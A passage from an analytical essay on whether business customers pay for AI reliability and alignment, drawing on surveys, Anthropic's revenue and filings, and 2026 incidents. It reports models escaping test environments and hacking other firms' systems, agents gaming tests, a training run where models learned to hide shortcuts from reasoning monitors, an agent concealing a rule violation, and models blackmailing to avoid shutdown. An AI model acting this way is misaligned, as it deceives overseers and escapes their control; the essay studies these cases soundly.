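These statistics may understate how much unreliability matters to firms that don't use AI, because respondents mostly choose from a list of reasons, and the list may not include unreliability. None of DSIT's nine specific barriers concerned wrong or inconsistent output. Nor do any of the eight reasons in the Eurostat data reported in *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026). British firms could have answered "other", but only 5% did, and people rarely write in an answer when the list offers several plausible ones.

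ONS's (2026) questionnaire for its June survey has an option closer to unreliability, "lack of trust in artificial intelligence technology product safety or transparency". When ONS discusses the leading obstacles, it mentions expertise and cost but not lack of trust. Accuracy is also on the questionnaire, but as a factor that might have influenced a firm's use of AI.

Reliability can rank first when pollsters include it as an answer. The market research company YouGov asked small British businesses that use software about their top barriers to adopting AI. Sixty-five percent chose reliability and accuracy, and 51% chose data security and privacy. YouGov was asking about AI as a replacement for existing software, and 80% of the businesses using traditional software were satisfied with it. People used to software that gives the same answer every time may be especially bothered by AI that gives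 varying answers.

Even a perfect list would miss obstacles that firms haven't reached yet. Suppose that 60 of 100 firms see no use for an agent, 20 see a use but lack the skills, and the other 20 try one and find it too unreliable to work alone. If each firm gives one reason, only 20% will name unreliability. But if the first two problems were solved, the other 80 firms might also find agents too unreliable, and then there would still be no agents working unsupervised.

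Concerns about "trust" are also hard to interpret because people can describe the same reliability failure in different ways. Suppose the wholesaler's agent emails one supplier's bank details to another. The head of accounts payable calls this an accuracy problem, the IT department calls it a security incident, and the company's lawyer calls it a privacy breach. In a survey, each would tick a different box. Some of the 31% in the Harvard Business Review survey who named security and privacy may have been worried about mistakes like this one, and so may some of the Sinch respondents who withdrew agents over leaks. Others were probably thinking of hackers, or of what a developer does with its customers' data.

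The number of firms that count as non-users also depends on the survey questions. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* notes that the US survey normally has one general question about AI, while the European one covers eight specific technologies and may pick up uses that the American question misses. Bonney and colleagues found that 18% of US firms used AI in a business function, while 23% had workers who used it for their tasks. Some managers who say AI doesn't apply to their business may have employees who use it every day.

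The table shows how little the studies have in common.

| Study | Who answered | Who ran or paid for it | Most common answer | Where unreliability came |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | People who build agents, 2025 | Universities, IBM and a bank | Technical performance is the top challenge (38% of 29) | First, but combined with speed and cost |
| Lichtenberg, on the Harvard Business Review survey | 603 business and technology leaders, July 2025 | Workato (automation software) and Amazon (cloud computing) | Security and privacy (31%) | Second, as output quality (23%) |
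| PYMNTS | 60 executives at large US firms, May 2026 | A payments publisher that sells advertising | Agents may look things up but not act (85% to 100%) | Reasons not reported |
| Sinch | 2,527 managers and executives at large firms, January 2026 | Sinch (messaging and calls) | Withdrew an agent over leaked data (31%) | Second, as made-up statements or brand risk (21%) |
| Smith, on US Census data | North Carolina firms not planning to use AI, winter 2025–26 | US government | AI doesn't apply to the business (63%) | Not among the reasons reported |
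| DSIT | 3,500 UK firms, early 2025 | UK government | No identified use (71%) | Not on the list |
| ONS | UK firms with at least ten employees, June 2026 | UK government | No obstacle (41%) | Only as distrust of safety or transparency |
| AI Council at BCCI, on Eurostat data | EU firms that considered AI but don't use it, 2025 | EU statistics office | Lack of expertise (70%) | Not on the list |
| YouGov | Small UK firms that use software | YouGov (market research) | Reliability and accuracy (65%) | First |

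### Using an agent and letting it act

The evidence that unreliability keeps most firms from using AI at all is weak. Official statistics point to firms having no use for AI or lacking the skills to use it. The statistics have gaps, so they don't rule out unreliability, but they don't show that it matters more than these other reasons. Unreliability might be part of why firms say they have no use for AI. For example, a builder who has heard that AI makes things up may not spend much time thinking about how to use it.

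In DSIT's interviews, where people could answer in their own words, firms often worried about accuracy, and those that didn't use AI were more likely to distrust it. But most firms said their concerns had not prevented or delayed deployment. In DSIT's survey, 84% of firms with AI had a person check or contribute to its output at least to some extent, and only 2% had no human involvement. Only 7% of the firms with AI used agents, though, and about a third of the firms using or planning to use agents reported significant barriers, compared with 18% for text generation.

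Unreliability matters more when a firm decides whether to let an agent act without supervision. The engineers, the Harvard Business Review respondents and the PYMNTS executives all described firms that use AI but restrict what it can do, and the engineers said they did so to keep it reliable. In the other two groups, worries about security, the law or old computer systems could explain some of the restrictions. A better test would be to give the same firms a more reliable agent and see whether they relaxed their limits. Anthropic's record of its own employees comes close to this test. They intervened less as Claude Code got better at hard tasks, but they were using their own company's product.

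So better reliability would mainly win developers more of the work that customers now check or do themselves. That could be worth a lot of money, but the incentive is weaker than the optimists describe, because developers can still sell a mediocre agent to firms that will supervise it.

The same restrictions also make it easier for firms to use a misaligned agent. An agent that can only look things up cannot pay a fraudster, even if it tries to. But it may still see a lot. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 69% of the deployed systems retrieved confidential or sensitive data. To pass on suppliers' bank details, an agent would need permission to read them and a way to send messages, and a firm might grant both without letting it make payments.

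## Do business customers choose suppliers for their safety?

The wholesaler still has to decide whose agent to buy, however tightly it limits what the agent can do. If several developers' agents process invoices about equally well, it could choose the developer that has worked hardest on alignment, or even pay that developer more. Developers would then profit from alignment even though no customer could check it directly.

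Anthropic is a good test case because it promotes safety as a reason to buy its products and sells mainly to businesses. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, put business customers' share of Anthropic's revenue at 80% in June 2026. But if Anthropic's models are both the safest and the best at their work, the company will win customers even if none of them care about safety. Its sales are therefore evidence of demand for safety only when buyers had to give up some performance, money or freedom to get the safer product.

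### What Salesforce's customers asked for

Customers sometimes ask for safety. Salesforce sells software for managing sales and customer service. Its customers in finance and health care pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they felt the Claude models were more secure than rivals', according to Nick Johnston, who leads Salesforce's technology partnerships. Kahn, who reported Johnston's account in a December 2025 Fortune profile of Anthropic, adds that independent safety benchmarks support the customers' view.

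Business customers seem to have used "secure" to mean hard to misuse. Many thought it was harder for users to make Claude reveal company secrets, produce hate speech or explain how to build a bioweapon. A bank has good reason to want this, and can partly test for it by paying people to attack the chatbot and counting how often they succeed. But a model that resists manipulation by outsiders can still have a goal of its own, which those attackers might never find.

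Kahn writes that Claude was winning business customers "largely because it performs better than rivals at tasks businesses care about", above all coding. Figma, which makes design software, was impressed by Claude's code and chose the model for a product that turns typed instructions into working apps. The drug company Novo Nordisk compared many models and built a system around Claude that cut the time to compile a clinical trial report from at least 12 weeks to about 15 minutes. With a gain that large, a modest difference in safety between suppliers would hardly affect the decision.

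Microsoft's choice is the most informative, because its heavy investment in OpenAI gave it a financial reason to stay. It had used only OpenAI's models in its Copilot office assistant, but switched after finding that Claude handled spreadsheets and presentations better. Figma kept OpenAI's and Google's models for other features. Companies that pick a different model for each feature are comparing the models' work. They may also care how each developer approaches safety, but nothing in these cases suggests that safety determined their choices.

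Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, describes the appeal of safety partly in terms of reliability. She told Kahn that many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to do what they asked without making things up. That is a good reason for the wholesaler to buy an invoice agent, but a scheming agent would be reliable in this way too.

Convenience probably matters as well. Amazon, which has committed $8 billion to Anthropic, built Claude into its cloud service, so firms that already kept their data there could start using Claude easily. *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said Anthropic's success had shown her the value of selling through several cloud companies, which OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had made difficult.

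### A third of the market, according to an investor

The best-known figures on market share come from Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic. It estimated from survey data that Anthropic had about a third of the business market in 2025, OpenAI 25% and Google about 20%. OpenAI disputes the numbers and points out that it has more than a million business customers, while Anthropic claimed 300,000.

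Menlo gains if Anthropic looks popular, but some other evidence also suggests that Anthropic was ahead. Kahn reports that in the summer of 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI gave investors figures for sales through their APIs, the interfaces that other firms use to build products on a model. Anthropic's figure was $3.1 billion and OpenAI's was $2.9 billion, a lead of 7%, whereas Menlo's figures imply a lead of about a third.

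Even a perfect measure of market share wouldn't show why customers chose Anthropic, but surveying them about their reasons could help. In the first half of 2026, the research firm Futurum Group surveyed 820 people who make decisions about AI. The leading measures of success were productivity (55%) and lower costs (51%), according to the firm's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*. This is only weak evidence that businesses buy performance, because the way a business measures success can differ from its reasons for choosing a supplier. For example, a firm that chose its delivery vans partly for their brakes would still judge them by how many parcels they delivered.

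### What Anthropic told its investors

A prospectus is in some ways a better source than an interview, because investors can sue a company that misleads them. But lawyers include every risk they can think of, so a warning in a prospectus doesn't show that anyone expects the event.

The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) presents the company's legal form as a sign of its commitment to safety. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated purpose and the interests of people the company affects. That purpose is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. If every safety measure paid for itself, the directors would have nothing to balance, so the structure makes more sense if Anthropic expects some safety measures to cost its shareholders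 money.

The company also warns that its reputation for safety could hurt it. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes its statement that its position could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". This harm would come from governments, but it could reach customers. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports a separate warning, about the company's dispute with the Pentagon, that customers may delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra protection in their contracts.

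Anthropic also acknowledges that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". A customer who pays extra for alignment relies on the seller's measurements, so if these get worse, it would be harder to choose Anthropic for its alignment.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company in the filing, and played down the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On his reading, the company will accept evaluators working inside it but won't slow down development unless the rest of the industry does too. If customers paid enough for caution, a developer could profit from slowing down alone. Anthropic evidently doesn't expect that, although it may also believe that slowing down alone would do nothing for safety.

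### The summer of 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026). Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained access to other organizations' live systems without permission.

Customers had learned something about these developers' models that they could not have learned from any trial on old invoices. If businesses refuse AI they can't trust, some of these customers should have responded. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst named Rolfes lists slower deployments and damage to businesses' trust among the ways rogue agents could affect Anthropic's investors.

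The third quarter ran from July to September, so at least two months of it came after both disclosures.

| Revenue in 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion | 47% |
| OpenAI | about $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion | nearly 50% |
| OpenAI, business customers only | about $2.5 billion | about $5 billion | about 100% |

Anthropic's figures come from its amended prospectus, as reported by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. OpenAI's total figures come from 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Bloomberg. The bottom row is an estimate based on Friar's statements that business revenue doubled and now makes up half the total, and that consumer revenue rose 20%. Her statements are consistent, since working backward from $5 billion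 each gives second-quarter revenue of $2.5 billion from businesses and $4.2 billion from consumers, or $6.7 billion in total.

The two companies' totals aren't directly comparable. Anthropic counts everything its cloud partners' customers pay for its models, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partners' sales. Comparing each company's total with its own total from the previous quarter mostly avoids this problem.

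OpenAI's business revenue doubled in the quarter in which it disclosed that its models had hacked another company. Friar attributed the growth to coding and cybersecurity products and an agent platform called Dots. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the company's recovery to competitive new models, aggressive price cuts and more emphasis on agents. Some customers may have left over the Hugging Face incident, but many more must have signed up or increased their spending.

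Anthropic's growth slowed sharply, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Some slowdown was likely even without the incidents, because growth of 144% a quarter would have taken Anthropic's quarterly revenue past $400 billion within a year. The slowdown also looks milder in dollars, since the company added $6.8 billion of quarterly revenue in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third.

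Lower prices explain a little of the slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price reductions and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. Without them, growth would have been 52% at the same usage. Mowshowitz suggests other causes: customers disliked some of Anthropic's recent models, OpenAI's Astra model was impressive, one of Anthropic's models had problems over data retention, and business use of AI may dip in the summer.

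The government may have reduced supply as well. According to the newsletter *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a federal order on June 12 suspended Anthropic's two most powerful models, and they were still unavailable when the newsletter appeared. If the suspension lasted into July, customers who wanted those models couldn't buy them. Computing capacity was probably tight too. In the third quarter, Anthropic used $5.0 billion of capacity bought under short-term commitments, at much higher prices than under its long-term contracts. It would have had less need to do that if it had been losing customers, although some of the capacity may have gone to research.

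If Mowshowitz's explanation is right, it suggests that business customers value model quality and price. For one quarter, Anthropic, the company best known for safety, had the less impressive models, while its main rival had good ones at falling prices. The rival's business revenue doubled, and Anthropic's growth slowed despite its reputation. This doesn't prove that safety doesn't matter to buyers, because they may have thought the two companies equally safe or unsafe after July.

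### Nobody cancels, or nobody says so

Anthropic's net revenue retention also seems to rule out widespread cancellations. This measure normally compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same customers spent a year earlier, counting those who left as spending nothing. PitchBook estimated in June that Anthropic's was 140% to 170%. Rijo reports that the figure in Anthropic's prospectus, for the end of September, was about 900%.

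Retention can be this high even if many customers leave. Suppose 100 customers each spent $1 million last year. If 20 leave and the other 80 each spend $11.25 million this year, the group spends $900 million and retention is 900%. Retention would also be 900% if all 100 stayed and each spent $9 million. Because the figure compares spending a year apart, most of the growth behind it probably happened before July.

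Direct evidence on cancellations is mostly anecdotal. *Hugging Face incident charged up interest in agentic AI, say pros* (Tredger, 2026) reports that Anna Collard of KnowBe4, which sells security training, said in October that nobody she spoke to was cancelling agent programs. Most of the people Tredger quotes work for security firms, which benefit when businesses buy agents and worry about them. But they also talk to many customers and had little reason to hide widespread cancellations if they saw them.

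Another of Tredger's sources, Richard Ford of the security company Integrity360, said that headlines about Hugging Face had made some boards want to use AI agents to attack their own companies' systems and find the weaknesses first. The incident made agents more attractive to these customers by showing what agents can do.

Collard did see a change in what boards ask. They want to know what an agent could reach if it tried, whether anyone watches it in real time, and whether the company running the model can prove that it keeps its own agents contained. Only the last question could give a safer developer an advantage, and a board can ask it without making the answer a condition of the contract. Anthropic's accounts show customers bargaining over price. About 250 customers had each brought in at least $10 million over the previous year, which should give them enough power to demand evidence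 about safety. Some may have done so, but the filing's revenue figures would reflect only the discounts.

### What large buyers changed

Many buyers seem to have put their effort into their own controls on agents. *AI agents are going rogue* (Kell, 2026) describes how several large companies do this. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, has put its authorized models, agents and company data on one platform that around 90,000 employees can use. Employees can build their own agents, but a central team has to approve them. Workday, a business software company, keeps a register of all its agents and sells the same system to customers.

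Cisco's operations chief, Thimaya Subaiya, won't authorize any agents sold by outside vendors. His stated reason was to avoid "agent sprawl" across the company, rather than distrust of the AI. Cisco introduced the platform in August, so it had probably planned it before the July disclosures. The financial software company Intuit tracks every request to its AI system and records every response, but its engineers had included a security layer in their first sketch of that system. These examples show what careful buyers do, but they are only weak evidence that the incidents prompted it.

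Intuit's technology chief, Alex Balazs, said that anyone who relies on the model itself to do the right thing is "expecting too much of these frontier LLM companies". A buyer who takes this view has less reason to pay for alignment. If Intuit has to build the same controls whichever model it uses, a better-aligned model saves it money only where those controls might fail.

Security advisers were telling smaller firms much the same thing. *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, 2026) reports their advice that businesses can no longer assume a developer's built-in safeguards will be enough. Ford recommended blocking agents' outgoing internet traffic and giving them passwords that expire within hours. *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value* (Townsend, 2026) describes security chiefs adding limits for agents with too many permissions. By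 November, according to *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn* (Murphy, 2026), the advice included retesting agents whenever the underlying model changes. A firm that followed this advice would no longer rely on an older model's good record.

Businesses may not follow this advice, and several of these advisers sell the controls they recommend. Fred Rica of the consultancy BDO told Alspach that many businesses still have no central way to control their agents. The best sign of a wider change may be the VentureBeat surveys, in which firms were less willing to allow unreviewed software changes in August than in July. The timing fits a reaction to the disclosures, but the drop may instead have come from the change in who answered the surveys.

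### Why a worried customer might stay

A firm that cares about alignment might have had good reasons not to cancel. Alspach's sources pointed out that most businesses use agents in very different conditions from the tests in which the incidents occurred, and that some of those tests had deliberately reduced safeguards. Balazs took some comfort from this, and from the leading developers' willingness to slow down when problems arise. He could reasonably prefer a developer that discloses its incidents to one that stays quiet. If customers punished every disclosure, developers would have a reason to look less hard for problems or hide them.

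Customers also had few clearly safer alternatives. On August 5, Meta said its model had broken into an outside company's systems during a test, and a few days later researchers found that a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had escaped its test environment to look up answers. Because several leading developers had such problems, a customer who wanted to punish unsafe behavior would have had to use less AI rather than switch suppliers.

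This makes the summer of 2026 poor evidence of how customers choose between suppliers, because there were no unaffected suppliers to compare with. It is better evidence of whether such incidents put businesses off AI agents altogether, which they don't seem to. An incident that involved only one developer and happened in ordinary commercial use would help measure how much customers prefer a safer supplier, because we could use sales at that developer and its rivals to see how many buyers switched.

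Customers have also had little time to respond. The wholesaler reviews its contract once a year, and many decisions that follow a July disclosure may come in the spring of 2027. But Anthropic attributed its third-quarter growth to higher usage, and a worried customer can reduce its usage before its contract is renewed.

### The Pentagon wanted fewer limits

The US military's quarrel with Anthropic looks like a customer punishing a supplier for being safe. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass surveillance within the US and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also named Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

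According to Nolan's account of the risk factors, a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had violated the company's right to free speech by retaliating against it. In September, a divided appeals court upheld the supply-chain label, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

The two sides disagreed about who decides what the model is for, which is a separate question from whether the model has hidden goals. An officer who wants to use an autonomous weapon without the developer's limits still has good reason to want it to follow orders, more than a wholesaler has to want the same of an invoice agent. The officer would probably reject a scheming model faster than anyone if there were a way to recognize one.

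No model could have been aligned with both sides in this dispute. A model that refuses to help with surveillance because Anthropic forbids it is doing what its developer wants rather than what its user wants, and a buyer may well see that as a defect. So the dispute shows that some customers will give up a product to avoid restrictions, but it isn't evidence that they don't care what the product is trying to do.

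Anthropic's sales are hard to interpret as evidence of demand for safety, because "safety" in its products covers resistance to misuse, reliability, limits on use and the search for hidden goals. A bank might buy Claude for its resistance to misuse, while a government agency drops it because of the limits on use. These decisions could offset each other in Anthropic's revenue, and neither would show whether customers value the search for hidden goals.

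Businesses don't seem to have followed the government's example in large numbers. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter, the first full quarter after Trump's announcement. Either federal contracts were a small part of its business or other demand more than made up for losing them. Some military suppliers may have avoided Claude because of the label, but they would be responding more to pressure from their own customer than to Claude's qualities.

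### A tenth of the price

In December 2025, Kahn wrote that most businesses would pay more for even slightly better accuracy on essential tasks, but that this could change as rival models caught up. IBM was already mixing models. Its commercial chief, Rob Thomas, said that its programming tool Bob needed Claude to satisfy users, but would probably have cost too much if IBM had built it only on Claude.

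Rivals' models were already considerably cheaper than Claude at the time, according to Kahn, and several Chinese companies had released powerful coding models for free. A firm still has to pay for the computers that run a free model, but the total cost may be much lower. A cheap model might, for instance, cost $1 a task and pass 65% of a firm's coding tasks, while an expensive one costs $10 and passes 85%.

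Which model the firm should prefer depends on what a failure costs. If each failure costs another L dollars, the average cost of a task is

Expensive model: 10 + 0.15L

Cheap model: 1 + 0.35L

The two are equal when L is $45. The cheap model is the better buy if a failure means that an engineer spends ten minutes discarding bad code, but not if it means a $200 mistake in the accounts. If a later version of the cheap model passed 80% of the tasks at the same price, the break-even point would rise to $180, and many buyers who had paid for quality would switch, as Kahn thought possible.

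A firm can also use both models. If automatic tests reliably catch failures, it can send every task to the cheap model first and pass only the failed 35% on to the expensive one. The average cost is $1 plus 35% of $10, or $4.50, and if the expensive model can do everything that the cheap one can, the firm still gets 85% of the tasks done. But if the cheap model altered the tests instead of fixing the program, it would appear to have succeeded, and the firm would not pass the task on. The saving depends on the cheap model not gaming its tests, which gives the buyer a commercial reason to care about one kind of misalignment.

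Neither formula has a term for hidden goals. A buyer could add one by multiplying the chance that each model is scheming by the damage it might do, but neither number can be estimated from the pass rates. A firm comparing pass rates of 65% and 85% would make the same choice whether the cheaper model was better or worse aligned than the expensive one.

### Putting a price on alignment

A choice experiment would measure what buyers will pay for safety better than sales figures such as Anthropic's, which reflect many motives at once. A researcher could show purchasing managers many pairs of invoice-processing agents that differ at random in price, error rate, limits on use and whether an independent team has searched the model for hidden goals. Because these features vary separately, the managers' choices would show how much they value each one.

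In a simple version, the two agents are identical except that one has passed the search and costs more. Suppose most managers choose the searched agent when it costs 5 cents more an invoice, half choose it at 10 cents more, and few choose it at 20 cents more. The typical manager values the search at about 10 cents an invoice. The earlier example of adverse selection assumed that customers would pay $1.20 more for an agent they knew to be trustworthy, and this experiment could measure how much more they would actually pay.

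Managers may say they would pay more in hypothetical choices than they would actually spend from their firm's budget. A cloud marketplace could measure willingness to pay more accurately by offering real customers the same model with and without the additional search, at prices that vary randomly between customers.

At 10 cents an invoice, the wholesaler would pay $4,000 a year. If a scheming agent would cost it $1 million, the search is worth that much if it lowers the chance of buying one over the year by at least 0.4 percentage points. The hypothetical check that cut the risk from 14% to 3% would be worth about $2.70 an invoice, so a manager who will pay only 10 cents believes either that the risk is smaller or that the check is less effective.

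A manager might offer a low price because they think that scheming is very rare, that the search wouldn't find it, or that the firm's own controls would prevent most of the damage. They might also never have considered the possibility. To distinguish these reasons, the researcher could explain the risk to half the managers before they choose, and ask all of them afterward how likely they think it is. If the explanation raised the price managers would pay, the low figure came partly from ignorance, and developers could raise demand for alignment by informing their customers. If it changed their estimate of the risk but not the price, they probably doubted the search or trusted their own controls.

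## Does making an AI system more reliable make it more aligned?

The last premise in the argument that businesses will refuse AI they can't trust is that preventing an agent's costly failures also makes its goals match what its developer and user intend. If that is true, buyers get alignment along with reliability and don't have to pay extra for it. Reliable but misaligned agents should then be rare, and it matters less that customers can't recognize them.

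### Four kinds of reliability

The wholesaler has judged agents by their success rate, which leaves out much of what makes an agent dependable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four dimensions taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Kapoor and Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, both worked on the paper.

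An agent is consistent if it gets the same result each time it repeats a task. The paper's measure of this is

C = the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose the wholesaler tries two agents on ten kinds of invoice, five times each, and both get 60% right. One always succeeds with six kinds and always fails with the other four, so C is 1. The other succeeds three times out of five with every kind, so C is only 0.04. The wholesaler can safely use the consistent agent by sending the four difficult kinds to a clerk. With the inconsistent one, the clerk has to check everything.

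Robustness is how well the agent copes with changes that shouldn't matter. Rabanser and colleagues reworded the instructions, changed date formats and field names, and made tools fail at random, then compared the agent's success rate under these changes with its normal rate.

An agent is predictable if its stated confidence helps the user anticipate its mistakes. If an agent gets 90% of invoices right and reports 90% confidence on every one, its confidence matches its average accuracy, but a clerk still can't tell which invoices to check.

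The last dimension, safety, has a narrow meaning here. It covers how often the agent breaks a set of rules and how much harm results:

Safety = 1 − (chance of a violation × average severity of violations)

The safety score weights a minor violation at 0.25 and a serious one at 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 10% of tasks scores 0.975, while one that commits a serious violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99. The second agent scores better but could be the one that bankrupts the firm. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from their overall reliability score because averages can hide rare disasters in this way.

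The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 165 general office and research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. Over 24 months of releases, the models became much more accurate, but their overall reliability score rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely at all on the general tasks. Models that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Many models handled broken tools well but had trouble when someone reworded the request.

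The paper first appeared in February 2026. The later conference version covers models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and corrects a mistake in the consistency formula. Developers have since released stronger models, and the paper's two sets of tasks are a small sample of what businesses use agents for.

The finding is also less discouraging for buyers than it sounds, because the score measures reliability separately from accuracy. Suppose an agent improves from always handling six kinds of invoice to always handling nine. The wholesaler now has a quarter as many failures, but C stays at 1. The agent has become much more useful by the simple threshold rule, which depends only on the success rate.

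### What these measures would catch

Rabanser and colleagues leave value alignment out of their study. They warn that high reliability scores don't rule out an agent whose goals conflict with what its user wants. How much their measures would reveal depends on the kind of misalignment:

| Dimension | Would it reveal an agent that edits purchase orders to match invoices? | Would it reveal an agent that behaves well until it has wider payment rights? |
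|---|---|---|
| Consistency | No, if the agent edits them every time | No |
| Robustness | No, if the trick works however someone words the request | No |
| Predictability | Yes, if the agent is confident and a checker counts the edits as failures | No |
| Safety | Yes, if the rules forbid changing purchase orders | Only once the agent acts |

Even the agent that edits purchase orders could do well on all four if the firm only counts how many documents match. Rabanser and colleagues avoided this problem in their customer-service tests by having an AI model read the full record of each exchange and look for unauthorized changes, wrong amounts, skipped identity checks and ways around company policy.

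Recent models broke these rules much less often. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is probably more often a mistake than a sign of bad motives. Models also became better at judging their own chances of success. The researchers suspect that developers trained for both improvements on purpose, though they couldn't confirm it. If they are right, some of the work that makes agents more attractive to customers also makes them more obedient, at least where someone has written down the rules and checks whether agents follow them.

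### Programs that only pass their tests

Reward hacking in programming is the clearest case of customers getting a form of misalignment fixed. In early 2025, programmers complained that Claude Sonnet 3.7 sometimes made tests pass by writing code that recognized the test and returned the expected answer. The program then failed on other inputs.

Three months after releasing that model, Anthropic announced Claude 4 and said the new models were 65% less likely to use shortcuts or loopholes in tasks especially prone to them. It added in its safety documentation that simple instructions not to cheat worked well on the new models but had often failed on Sonnet 3.7.

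OpenAI reported similar progress when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. In one test, it asked models about images that it had removed from the question. Its earlier model o3 gave a confident answer anyway 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. In a sample representative of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, the share of deceptive responses fell from 4.8% to 2.1%. During training, OpenAI had given GPT-5 impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do them.

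The developers designed and scored these tests themselves. Anthropic had also already described the problem with tests in its documentation when it released Sonnet 3.7, so complaints were not the only reason for the improvement. But customers gave it a strong commercial reason to fix the problem. Suppose a model games the tests in 4% of tasks and each case costs a firm $200 to find and repair. A 65% reduction lowers the rate to 1.4% and saves the firm an average of $5.20 a task.

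A market should handle this kind of misalignment well. It costs the buyer money, leaves evidence in the code, and affects so many customers that some are bound to notice, so q is high in the reputation model.

A model that gets caught taking shortcuts less often may just have found ones that are harder to see, so the figures don't prove that it takes fewer of them.

### Google's accidental experiment

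Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of cheating. OpenAI found that monitoring a model's written reasoning works far better than monitoring only its actions and final outputs.

In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to what the model wrote while reasoning. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while signs of cheating in the model's solutions became 26% more common, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

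To see what these figures could mean together, suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and the number rose by the same 26%:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 888 | 801 |
| Shortcuts it did not mention | 112 | 459 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,260 |

There would be more shortcuts than before, and four times as many silent ones, but a developer that only counted suspicious words would think it had removed more than half the problem.

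Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning. The model in that run kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which makes it more likely that the penalty caused the silence. But this was one small run, and Google says it was not part of any model it sells. The 26% figure measures features of the solutions that tend to accompany cheating, so cheating itself may have increased by a different amount.

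*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning. OpenAI also recommends against putting strong pressure on models' reasoning, because this doesn't remove all the misbehavior and can teach a model to hide its intentions. OpenAI measured the fall in deceptive responses from 4.8% to 2.1% partly by reading its models' reasoning, so the figure is most informative if training hasn't put such pressure on that reasoning.

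Customers like the wholesaler complain about what an agent does, such as its payments and emails, and often can't see its reasoning at all. OpenAI suggests that developers could show users a summary of the reasoning instead of training the original to look presentable. If training affected only what it directly rewarded, customer complaints would change the agent's actions and leave its reasoning as a reliable record for the developer.

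*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways training can make a model's reasoning misleading, even if developers penalize only its outputs. A model trained to produce safe-looking answers may learn to make its reasoning look safe too. And because a model's answer depends on the reasoning before it, innocent-looking reasoning may make an innocent-looking answer more likely, so training that rewards the answer also strengthens that reasoning. The paper also introduces two countermeasures that help, so developers may be able to limit the problem. But they would need a motive to use them, and customers who see only the answers would not notice the difference.

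*Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* gives an example of what such customers can miss in an apparently working agent, this one from an official Google tutorial. When a tool returned something unexpected, the model noted in its reasoning that a rule applied and that it could comply by refusing. It broke the rule anyway and concealed this from the user, after reasoning about what evaluators could observe. A user who saw a plausible answer would have had no reason to complain. If the instructions were ambiguous, the violation may have been less deliberate than it looks, but that wouldn't explain the concealment.

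### Teaching to the test

Customers complain about particular faults. The developer can fix each one by training the model on similar cases, or it can try to change whatever disposition in the model produces them. Anthropic has compared the two approaches, though on faults that its own researchers found, not ones that customers reported.

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace Claude's misbehavior mainly to a gap in its safety training. That training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, so it had taught the model how to talk to people but not how to behave when it had tools and a job to do.

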